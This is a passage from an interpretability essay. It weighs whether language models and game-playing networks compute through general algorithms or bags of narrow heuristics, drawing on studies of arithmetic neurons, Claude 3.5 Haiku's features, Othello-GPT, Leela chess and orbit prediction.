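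This count is too low because it leaves out the step of determining which rules apply. A model that stored every combination of remainders and tens digits separately would need 4 + 25 + 400 + 100 = 529 entries. That is still far fewer than 10,000, and a short instruction (add the remainders, add the tens) generates all of them. The same entries can therefore be described as 529 narrow rules or as an algorithm, depending on whether one examines them individually or knows the instruction that generates them.

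The four rules also predict which mistakes to expect. Give each rule one point to award to every answer that fits it:

| What goes wrong | Answers with the most points | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85 | None |
| No size estimate | 5, 25, 45 and so on up to 185 | A multiple of 20 |
| Size estimate 20 too high | 105 | 20 |
| No remainder for 20 | 75, 85, 95 | 10 |
| Remainder for 20 is 15, not 5 | 75, 95 | 10 |
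| No rule for odd and even | 85 | None |

Losing the rule for odd and even does no harm here, because every number that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 20 is odd. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, removing the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability towards neighbouring answers. Waves explain the difference because they give near misses a partial score. If the model's six periods (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) all had equal strength, 85 would score 6, while 84 and 86 would each score about 3.06. Without period 2, the scores would be 5 and about 4.06, so the lead would shrink from 2.94 to 0.94. All-or-nothing rules therefore describe that layer poorly, even where they identify the right neurons.

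The same calculation may help explain why GPT-J so often misses by 10. Of the four circles in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix, only the one with period 100 separates 85 from 75 and 95, and with equal strengths it puts 85 ahead by just 0.19. With Llama's six periods, the lead is 2.88. This is only a rough guide, because the real strengths are certainly not equal and the helix also has a linear term.

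### The reconciling argument, premise by premise

Such a collection of rules is arguably an algorithm if the rules cover every input in the domain, a few variables organize them, and they combine in the same way whatever the input. The same few steps would then apply to every case, and it wouldn't matter that the network spreads each step over many neurons.

Many single neurons have incomplete *coverage*, because their heuristics miss some of the prompts they should apply to. Overlapping neurons can fill these gaps, and they apparently do for small sums, since Llama-3.1-8B gets nearly all of them right. Coverage is less reliable for multiplication, which Llama3-8B gets wrong more often.

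Feucht and colleagues also found a gap in their own account. When they removed all the other neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors occurred when both numbers were large. They suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods. In the example, this corresponds to keeping the remainders but losing part of the size estimate.

*Organization* is the premise with the most direct evidence. The 28 neurons fall into groups by period, and different groups write to directions at right angles to each other, so a change on one circle does not affect the others. We would not expect a loose collection of rules to divide so neatly.

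But Feucht and colleagues looked only for neurons that write to the result, and only in one layer. Nikankin and colleagues selected many more neurons, including some with no obvious place in a scheme of remainders and sizes, such as those for two equal numbers or for the division results 1, 2, 7 and 8. Rules tied to a single operand are harder to judge. A neuron that detects a second number ending in 8 could be part of the scheme, supplying half of a last-digit calculation. It could also favour certain answers regardless of the first number, which no rule for addition would do.

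The architecture partly guarantees *uniform combination*, since all neurons add to the same running state. But this is also true of a loose bag of heuristics, so the premise must also require that neurons respond to the relevant variables wherever they occur and that later layers use the result in the same way.

There is some evidence that many narrow neurons can add up to a general algorithm. In Llama-3.1-8B, neuron 8409 has a period of 10 and responds similarly to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June. It also fires for seventeen hours after 16:00, where only the last digits of the numbers match those in the other two problems. The transfers between months and plain sums suggest that later layers can use a total from either source. But many transfers failed, and the circles alone controlled the answer only when the researchers enlarged them, so later layers may also use other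 information.

The argument looks fairly strong for small sums in this one model. Nobody has shown a comparable organization for multiplication or division, and the result for addition gives little reason to assume one.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The discussion so far has been about neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also train a second network to reproduce the output of a model's layers using a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at any token. These units are called learned features, and they are usually easier to label than neurons.

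In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used learned features to trace how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for "6 plus 9" activates features for sums that end in 5. The last digit settles the answer as long as the estimate is within 4 of the true sum. Here the estimate is off by 3, and the model answers 95.

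The team tested the paths by suppressing features. When they suppressed those for the final 6, the last-digit path largely shut down but the size estimate remained, and the model answered 98, as we would expect if the 9 were added to itself. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so we can't infer much from the exact wrong digits. Suppressing the rough-size features instead left the last-digit path intact. The two paths are therefore at least partly separable.

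Features such as "6 plus 9" work like entries in a lookup table, and the way features operate explains why the model needs something of this kind. Each feature is active when the sum of its inputs is positive. Write the input from the first number as u(a) and the input from the second as v(b), including any constant. A feature that detects sums of 5 must be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so

u(1) + v(4) > 0 and u(2) + v(3) > 0

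If we add these up and rearrange the terms, we get

[u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)] > 0

At least one of the brackets must be positive, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, although neither makes 5. A feature of this type therefore can't detect a sum in one step from the two separate numbers. The model needs an intermediate layer of narrower rules, which the lookup features provide. Some of the narrow rules may therefore exist because general addition requires them, although the proof doesn't carry over directly to Llama's neurons, which multiply two readings.

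The "6 plus 9" feature is also active when the addition isn't written with a plus sign. It was active in a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998 instead.

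The team concluded that the model combines several heuristics rather than following a single coherent procedure, partly because almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. That reasonably describes what they saw, but it doesn't exclude an algorithm in the sense used here. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, and addition modulo 10 generates the whole table. The case for an algorithm is weaker in the size path, whose features cover ranges of varying width that no known rule generates.

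The learned features are an approximation. The second network missed about a fifth of the activity it was supposed to reproduce, and the researchers grouped and labelled the features by hand. They acknowledge that there may be a simpler way to divide up the computation. They also asked the model how it had reached 95, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no trace of this in the features, so such explanations are not evidence that a model uses the school method.

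### Ten features on one curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) reports a clearer case of narrow units that belong to one simple structure. It examines how the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare this count with the length of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted line breaks correctly with high probability by the third line.

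The team found ten learned features that represent the number of characters so far. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Someone who saw only a list of these features would probably call them range heuristics, like the neuron for results between 150 and 180.

The researchers then averaged the model's running state over all tokens with the same character count, for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lie along a single twisting curve, and six directions capture 95 percent of the variation among them. The ten features are spread out along the curve. At most points two neighbouring features are active, and their relative strength shows where the count lies between their positions. A reconstruction from the ten features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's position.

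The model uses this curve. Removing its six directions in an early layer made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. In one prompt with 42 characters on the current line, the team replaced the count with other values by changing only those six directions, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

The geometry also simplifies the next step, comparing the character count with the line width, which is represented by a second curve. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, and these heads respond when the line is almost full. One rotation works for every line width, so this step needs no separate rules for lines of 40 and 60 characters. A single head is too imprecise, though, and one gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different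 offsets together cover the whole range, just as circles with different periods resolve each other's ambiguities when a model adds numbers.

The comparison of count and width comes close to being an algorithm, but the counting is rougher. Individual heads estimate the number of characters from the number of tokens, at about four characters per token, and then correct for longer or shorter tokens. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, disrupted some of the heads and reduced the probability of a line break. The model seems to combine a general comparison with learned estimates that usually work.

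Other variables don't always have such a tidy structure. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in three open models on four tasks: bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. It found curves tiled by narrow features where the model could compute the variable locally from a token's identity. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. A set of range features may therefore not lie on a simple curve, though patching confirmed that the directions found carried relevant information in all settings.

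### How the choice of unit affects the verdict

Gurnee and colleagues argue that features and geometry can describe the same thing equally truly, but not equally simply. Describing the model with features breaks it into many small parts and interactions, and they call the unnecessary part of this complexity a "complexity tax". For example, the ten character features appear to be ten separate rules to researchers who haven't found the curve. Whether a mechanism looks like a bag of heuristics therefore depends partly on the units researchers use to describe it.

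The number of rules depends only partly on how finely researchers divide up the model's activity. When Gurnee and colleagues trained feature sets of different sizes, the character features covered very similar ranges, but some split into several features. Between about 20 and 45 characters, for example, one feature was active for all line widths, another mainly for long lines, and a third mainly when the line was nearly full.

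Inaccurate feature labels can also make a well-organized mechanism look like a bag of heuristics. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the line-break analysis in open models and again found features whose activity peaks around a certain position, but the automatically generated labels often didn't mention the features' role in counting.

Geometry can also make a mechanism look tidier than it is. The points on Gurnee and colleagues' curve are averages over many tokens with the same count. Averaging removes whatever depends on the particular text, including exceptions that would need a separate rule to explain them. Fu and colleagues gave a similar warning in their work on number embeddings. A smooth shape shows organization only if interventions along it also work on individual prompts, and about equally well across the domain.

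Finding the shape may also require knowing the relevant variable. Gurnee and colleagues could draw the curve because they knew this variable was the number of characters. They learned this from the features, after a first attempt with classifiers and patching had gone badly. For a task whose variables nobody knows, researchers might be unable to find the shape and would be left with the list. Calling that list a bag of heuristics would then partly reflect what researchers don't yet know.

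### General and shallow mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz propose a philosophical account in which a language model can combine several kinds of mechanism, arranged in a hierarchy. Memorized text and shallow correlations are at the bottom. Above them are internal concepts, then connections between concepts that represent facts, and finally compact circuits that capture a principle behind many facts. They reject the view that language models approximate "Blockhead", a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that seems intelligent but only looks up its answers in an enormous table.

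Beckmann and Queloz base their standard for the higher levels on a common idea in the theory of knowledge, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected. A model that stores 10,000 sums separately doesn't connect them, whereas one that adds angles does. But they don't think that acquiring the better mechanism makes the shallow ones disappear. They suggest asking which mechanisms a model uses for a given task, and how high in the hierarchy these reach. If a model handles one sum by a general method and a similar-looking one by a shallow rule, its success on the first gives us less reason to trust it on the second than we would expect.

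One objection is that language models may not represent the circles and curves that researchers recover from them. A trained observer can find jet streams in a climate model's output, but no variable in the model stands for a jet stream, and we wouldn't say that the model understands them. Beckmann and Queloz discuss this objection in connection with Othello-GPT, where a later study weakened it by showing that simple linear classifiers can read the board from the model's state. For addition, the best reply is that copying a total from one task into another changes the answer as predicted. The objection still has some force where the only evidence is a good fit, as with the neurons in GPT-J.

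Another objection is to the idea that general and shallow mechanisms exist side by side. In Haiku's last-digit path, the general method is built from memorized facts such as "6 plus 9 ends in 5". Beckmann and Queloz describe their highest level as one at which a model stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. A lookup table used as one step of a general procedure does not fit well on either side of that contrast. If the reconciling argument is right, many supposed heuristics are components of the general mechanism, and treating them as a separate, shallower mechanism would count the same neurons twice.

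The bag-of-heuristics view may still be right about the rules that don't fit a general algorithm. The neuron for equal operands is plausibly a shortcut that runs alongside a more general way of subtracting. To show this, researchers would have to separate the two, for example by disabling the general mechanism and checking whether the model still answers "68 - 68 =" with 0.

### Experiments that could tell the difference

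One useful experiment would copy neuron activity from one sum into another. The numbers in 27 + 18 leave the same remainders when divided by 20 as those in 47 + 38, namely 7 and 18. If the neurons with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 respond only to remainders, the model should still answer 85 when their activity is copied from 27 + 18 into 47 + 38. Copying only the neurons that encode size should change the answer to 45. If the rules are tied to particular operands, both kinds of copying should often produce other answers. With all 10,000 pairs available, researchers could run this test thousands of times and map where the predictions fail.

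Removing single neurons would provide similar information. In an organized set, the damage from removing a period-5 neuron should depend only on the remainders when the two numbers are divided by 5. For example, it should be about the same for 47 + 38 as for 12 + 13, since both pairs have remainders 2 and 3. That allows at most 25 different levels of damage. In a loose set, the damage would vary even between pairs with the same remainders. The comparison would need to account for how strongly the model favored each answer before the removal, because a slight preference is easier to overturn.

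The 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified for addition could be used to test whether the bag of heuristics has a short description. Researchers could work out a scheme of periods and ranges from half of the neurons, then use it to predict when the other half fire and which answers they make more likely. Only an angle and a strength could be fitted to each neuron separately. The bag has a short description if the scheme predicts most of the held-out neurons much better than one fitted to shuffled data, but not if every neuron needs its own set of constants, as in the fits to GPT-J's neurons. Any neurons that the scheme fails to predict would be worth studying further, since they are the best candidates for true shortcuts.

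Training data could supply the remaining evidence. If a model's training text is public, researchers can count how often each sum appears in it. Suppose 47 + 38 is rare, but sums with the same last digits and sums of the same size are common. A model that uses an organized set of rules should solve 47 + 38 about as well as an equally hard sum that appears often. If its rules are fitted to particular numbers, it should do worse on the rare sum.

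## Do models rely on narrow rules outside arithmetic?

Board games are a good test because their rules are exact and researchers can compute the correct position after every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one opposing tile in a straight line between the new tile and another of the player's tiles. The trapped tiles then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in this game. The network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 25 million parameters. It receives only a list of moves such as "E6 F4 D3", with one token for each square, and never the board itself.

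To predict legal moves, the network has to determine who owns which tile. Later researchers showed that simple linear classifiers can tell from the network's running state whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or belongs to the opponent ("theirs"). If researchers edit the state until the classifiers output a different board, the predicted moves change to fit that board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models trained on the game, including versions of Mistral and Qwen, also learn the layout of the board. These results show that such networks represent the board, but not how they compute it.

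### A rule about square A4

The 2024 interim report on Othello-GPT, mentioned earlier, proposes that the network computes the board by adding up many local rules. An accompanying note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one of these rules in detail. Neuron 421 in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) fires when a player has just placed a tile on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are already occupied. It shifts the network's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning the opponent of the player to move next. The shift makes sense because a tile on A4 often traps the tiles next to it on that line, which then belong to the player who has just moved.

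Two neurons in layer 0 control neuron 421. Neuron 260 fires when A4 is the latest move and helps activate neuron 421. Neuron 377 suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is still empty. If B4 was played earlier, three attention heads carry a signal from its token that keeps neuron 377 silent. The note doesn't trace the corresponding check for C4.

The rule is a heuristic even in the strict sense, because it is sometimes wrong. It checks that B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them. In 13 of the 50 games the note examines, playing A4 did not turn both squares into "theirs". In six of these games, one of the squares was empty and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, B4 or C4 belonged to the player to move, and the neuron fired anyway. Later layers corrected the mistake by layer 4 at the latest.

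A single rule explains only a small part of a change in the model's estimate of a square. In the first game examined, the estimate for C4 moved from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. Neuron 421 contributed about 37 percent of that shift, and the move to A4 accounts for about 60 percent of the neuron's activity, so the rule explains 20 to 25 percent of the shift. Two similar neurons contributed roughly another 30 percent. We would expect such small shares from a bag of heuristics, but the claim that the rest of the board works the same way is only a conjecture in the note.

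### From the board to the legal moves

The interim report also examined how the network computes legal moves from its internal board. A move is legal if the board contains one of 1,036 patterns, each an empty square followed by a line of one or more opposing tiles and then one of the player's own. The team treated each neuron as a yes-or-no detector and compared it with groups of patterns that make the same move legal. On 60,000 boards, 610 neurons matched such a group with very few false alarms or misses. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75 percent of the patterns.

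The team then removed these neurons. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percent and changed that of other moves by 0.03 percent. In the last layer, removal raised the probability of the matching move by 15 percent, so neurons there suppress legal moves. The team suggests that the last layer may even out differences between legal moves, because the training games consist of random legal moves and the best prediction gives each one the same probability. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played so far. They are plausible shortcuts, since corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game, but an exact procedure would not need them.

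Each of the 1,036 patterns starts at one of the 64 squares, runs in one of the eight directions, passes one or more opposing tiles and ends on one's own. This rule generates exactly 1,036 patterns, including some for the four central squares, where nobody can move because they are occupied from the start. By the standard of description length, the pattern neurons therefore resemble the binary adder, whose many checks also follow from one rule. According to the interim report, however, the rule about A4 doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, so no known instruction generates it together with its neighbours. The case that Othello-GPT uses a bag of heuristics is therefore stronger for how it computes the board than for how it finds the legal moves. The team called the bag its best guess and could not rule out that the model also learns a succinct algorithm.

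### A failed test, and the limits of eight layers

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a forum post based on a bachelor's thesis, tested a family of exact rules for flipping tiles. Each rule specifies a direction, the number of tiles to flip and the tile at the end of the line. The author assigned a neuron to a rule if, over 10,000 games, the neuron was clearly more active when the rule applied. For each move, the author then kept the neurons in a layer whose rules applied and set the rest to their average activity. If the kept neurons cause the flips, the same tiles should still change colour on the model's internal board. But keeping them preserved the flips no better than averaging every neuron in the layer, except in later layers, where many neurons were kept.

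The author considers this mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because the test covered only one family of rules, the criterion for assigning neurons could have been stricter, and the code may contain a bug. The test also used exact rules, whereas neuron 421's activation doesn't depend on who owns B4 and C4 or where the line ends. A network that relies on many loose rules could fail the test and still be a bag of heuristics.

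The post also describes a more regular mechanism in the attention heads. Most heads attend mainly to one player's moves, in almost the same pattern in every game. They seem to copy each tile's colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to those that flipped the tile. A simple model of this copying matched the network's internal board in 82 percent of cases, and in up to 97 percent for some combinations of layer, move number and square. The copying is a single approximate rule for the whole board, so Othello-GPT may combine it with local corrections.

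Some readers of the interim report doubted that a network with this architecture could do much better. A person would update the board after every move, up to 60 times in a game, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It also can't build on its finished boards for earlier moves, because each layer can only read what earlier layers computed at those positions, and the boards are finished too late to help with the current one. It has to use partial results from earlier moves instead, such as "this tile is probably theirs". Even a rule that holds everywhere on the board would need many copies, because the network has to check all squares in the same pass. Local rules that sometimes fail may therefore be close to the best solution available.

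### Shuffles in a few layers

For some tasks, transformers can compress a long chain of updates into a few layers. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to follow sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects and give the order after each shuffle. Most of the models started as Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model.

Two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle. A model can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles in one layer, combine the resulting pairs in the next, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 shuffles, since 2⁷ = 128. This method is called an associative scan, and some models showed signs of it. Classifiers could read the final order of longer sequences at deeper layers, and the length grew roughly exponentially with depth. Patching showed a matching pattern. At deeper layers, a longer early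 part of the sequence no longer mattered, because the model had already passed its information on.

Other models began with a shortcut called parity. Every shuffle is equivalent to either an even or an odd number of swaps, and whether the total for the whole sequence is even or odd rules out half of the possible orders (60 of 120 for five objects). Attention heads in early layers pick out the odd shuffles, and a scan then determines which of the remaining orders is correct. The parity rule is always correct, but it can't determine the final order on its own. In these models, parity remained accurate for longer sequences than the full answer did, and they generally coped less well with long sequences than the models that only used a scan.

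Which of the two methods a model learned sometimes depended only on the order of its training data. Pre-trained Pythia models tended to learn the plain scan, while those that started from random weights tended to learn the version with parity. Training a model on parity first made it more likely to learn the parity shortcut. A model's training history can therefore make a heuristic part of an otherwise general procedure, even if the task doesn't require it. Li and colleagues caution that a model using these methods must show the signs they found, but that the signs don't prove it uses them. They also leave open whether language models use the same methods on ordinary text.

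The structure of the two tasks suggests why Othello might not allow the same solution. Any number of successive shuffles of five objects amounts to one of 120 shuffles, so a short summary can replace a long stretch of the sequence. The effect of ten Othello moves depends on the board before them, and no obvious short summary covers every possible board. This is only an argument about the tasks, but it would explain why depth is a harder constraint in Othello.

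### Looking ahead in chess

The best evidence of a general procedure in a game-playing network comes from chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. They left out the engine's search program, so the network had to choose a move in one pass. Its rating on the chess site Lichess is still above 2600 under this restriction. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, but it is not a language model. Its 64 input positions stand for the squares of the current board instead of words.

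A chess network could choose good moves by recognizing promising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. To find cases where recognizing patterns might not be enough, the team selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network has computed this sequence, its information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

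For each puzzle, the team altered the board slightly, for example by adding one piece, in a way that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activity at one square in one layer from the altered board's run into the original run. In layer 10, copying the activity at the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Copying the activity at the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the target of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

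One attention head appears to pass this information from the square of the third move to that of the first. It has 4,096 attention weights in each puzzle, one for every pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that links these two squares reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 percent of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. A classifier that the team trained to predict the third move from the network's state was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent when the network had random weights.

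These results are hard to explain by independent rules that each respond to a cue on the current board, because the network's choice depends on something it has computed about a position two moves later. Other heads seem to work out the consequences of that later move. They follow the possible moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and blocking the relevant heads at the third move's square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the longer puzzles.

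But Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that seemed likely to require look-ahead, so the network may play many ordinary positions by heuristics. In 83 percent of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The results were weaker in the other puzzles, so some parts of the mechanism may be specialized for sacrifices. The researchers followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Leela had also learned from the results of an earlier version's search, so its training rewarded moves that a search would find.

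### Orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, judged networks by how they learn new tasks, without examining their internals. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with R² above 0.9999. If it had learned the mechanics behind the orbits, it should have needed only a little more training to predict the gravitational force on each planet.

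Given 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Researchers then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is a mass, and did not depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law every time.

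Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. The evidence that it had not learned Newton's law is strong, but the evidence for heuristics is weaker. If the network's force predictions were inaccurate, a formula search would partly fit their errors, which could differ from sample to sample. The network might also predict orbits by a general method that doesn't involve forces, as Kepler did by describing orbits as ellipses.

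*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues), a reply published in February 2026, supports this second possibility and traces part of the problem to the input. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with no indication of which values are close together. After training, a linear reading of the tokens recovered the coordinates only roughly (R² of about 0.86), which makes it hard to calculate distances and therefore gravity. In a simpler experiment with sine waves, when the number of tokens doubled, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

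Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They report that a transformer given a long stretch of the orbit fits an ellipse to it, while one given only the most recent positions represents forces. Neither method is a bag of heuristics. But Liu and colleagues used simpler data, with a single planet on an ideal orbit, so their results don't establish which method the original network used.

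Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. They randomly assigned a 0 or 1 to each board, trained the networks on a few examples, and checked whether they made the same prediction for different move sequences that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70, no better than one that had not been trained on the game (0.71). They also trained a Mamba network, which is not a transformer, to output the whole board. It often got tiles wrong, but the legal moves on the board it produced frequently matched those on the true board. This makes sense because its original training rewarded it only for predicting legal moves.

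### The claim that heuristics are all there is

The forum essay discussed earlier argues that language models in general are nothing more than bags of heuristics. This claim is almost impossible to refute because the essay defines heuristics loosely, so it adds a prediction that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics and their combined effect. A reader objected that the prediction doesn't follow, since a computer is hard to understand even though it is made of simple logic gates. The reader proposed limits that would make the claim testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others in earlier layers. The essay's author preferred to wait for more experiments. The author also concedes that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the available evidence probably exaggerates how common simple heuristics are.

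Another reader replied that the claim is literally false, arguing that language models that write out their reasoning also follow general procedures, and that planning or search can use heuristics in some steps without consisting entirely of them. The reader's main evidence was the shift cipher result described earlier, which allows other explanations. Leela is a better counterexample, although it isn't a language model and doesn't write out any steps.

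But the evidence from Leela refutes only a stricter version of the claim, in which a bag of heuristics means many rules that each support an answer separately. The attention head that links h4 to g6 doesn't fit that version, because it passes on the result of an earlier step. Under the essay's definition, the head is another heuristic, because it does something local and fairly simple. According to the essay, heuristics can also build on each other across layers and produce what others would call reasoning, so much of the disagreement is again about whether ordered rules count as a bag.

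### Where general procedures appear

The tasks differ in what training rewards and in how easily a network can combine its intermediate results:

| Task | Training target | Information to combine | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello | Legal moves | Up to 60 moves, with no obvious short summary | Local rules, with approximate copying of colours |
| Orbits, coordinates as tokens | Next position | A long stretch of the orbit | Unknown, but not Newton's law |
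| Orbits, continuous coordinates | Next position | Many or few recent positions | Ellipses or forces |
| Shuffles | Full order after each shuffle | Up to 100 shuffles, with short summaries | Associative scan, sometimes with parity |
| Chess puzzles | Results of a search | One board and possible later moves | Look-ahead, at least along one line |

The training target seems to matter. The networks that followed shuffles had to produce the full order after every step, so training always penalized a partial answer. A network that predicts legal Othello moves isn't penalized for confusing two boards that allow the same moves. But the target alone doesn't determine what a network learns. In orbit prediction, the same target led to ellipses or forces, depending on how much of the past the network received.

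Models are also more likely to learn a general procedure when a few layers can carry it out. Shuffles and modular addition both allow this, since their intermediate results stay small and always combine in the same way. If no general procedure fits in the network, training may only be able to find approximate rules. Even if one fits, training may put little pressure on the network to learn it when shortcuts usually work. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela on puzzles chosen to be too hard for a weaker network, and they don't claim that Leela uses it everywhere.

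Ordinary language models probably encounter both kinds of task, and the few results on them are mixed. They compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m largely by coarse cues, but Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one general comparison to decide when a line of text is full.

The research methods may account for part of the contrast. The team that studied Othello-GPT examined neurons one at a time, which makes local rules easier to find, whereas Li and colleagues looked for signs of procedures they had already described. A fairer comparison would keep the task the same and change one condition at a time. For example, researchers could train Othello networks of increasing depth, some to predict legal moves and others to output the full board after every move. If local rules disappeared in the deeper networks, a shortage of layers would be the likely cause of those rules. The training target would be the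 more likely cause if the rules disappeared only in networks that had to output the board.

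## What could the unexplained part of a circuit hypothesis consist of?

The rule about square A4 explained only a small part of one change in Othello-GPT's board. Most circuit hypotheses also leave something unexplained. Suppose a researcher has a hypothesis about how a model adds two-digit numbers. It includes neurons for the sum's remainders on division by 2, 5 and 20, neurons for the sum's rough size, and a formula for what each neuron computes. When only these parts are left working, they reach a faithfulness of 0.80. This hypothesis and its numbers are invented, as are the other scores and shares in the worked examples below. The other 20 percent could contain at least five things, so it is not necessarily a bag of heuristics.

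### Five candidates and what they predict

The model may use *heuristics that the hypothesis omits*. For example, a neuron might fire when the first number ends in 5 and make answers ending in 0 or 5 more likely. This helps with 45 + 35 = 80, but with 45 + 38 = 83 it makes wrong answers such as 80 and 85 more likely. A circuit without this neuron should do worse than the full model on the first sum and better on the second. These differences partly cancel out when averaged over prompts, so a heuristic can matter on many prompts and barely change the overall score.

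Researchers therefore have to look at the gap between the circuit and the model prompt by prompt. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* does this for a well-known GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. The circuit matches the model quite well on average but not on many single prompts, and a few of its faithfulness scores are in the tens of thousands of percent.

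*Memorized associations* would leave gaps at particular sums that share no cue. If 25 + 25 = 50 appears often in the training text, the model may have stored the answer. Restoring the neurons responsible would then repair 25 + 25 but not 25 + 26 or 24 + 24, whereas restoring a heuristic for equal numbers might help with both 25 + 25 and 24 + 24. The affected sums should also be common in the training text.

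The hypothesis may lack *further pieces of the same algorithm*, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds a threshold. Twenty neurons that each fall just below it can have a large effect together. If such pieces are missing, the circuit's errors should depend on the variables the algorithm uses. For example, if the example hypothesis lacks several weak neurons for the remainder after division by 20, the circuit should tend to confuse answers that are 10 apart, and how often it does so should depend only on the two numbers' remainders.

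*Interference* comes from unrelated computation. A model represents more features than its running state has dimensions, so features share directions. A component that reads one feature therefore also picks up traces of others. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer that completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse.

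Interference in this sense is irrelevant or harmful, so leaving it out should not reduce the number of sums the circuit gets right. It can still widen the gap between the model's probabilities and the circuit's, because the circuit then doesn't reproduce the model's noise. We expect that part of the gap to vary with details that don't matter for the sum, such as the text before the sum. However, an omitted component may cancel interference from a component that the circuit keeps, and then omitting it lowers accuracy.

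### Damage done by the test

The remaining candidate is an artifact of ablation rather than part of the model's mechanism. Ablation can put the model in states it never reaches by itself, and later layers may respond badly to them. For example, in the circles that encode numbers, every number lies on the edge, but the average over all numbers is at the centre. Replacing a component's output with its average can therefore give later layers an input they never normally receive.

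Patching can have the same effect. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two points on a circle of radius 1, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues also found that three common intervention methods moved the states of real networks away from their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless, because later layers may ignore it.

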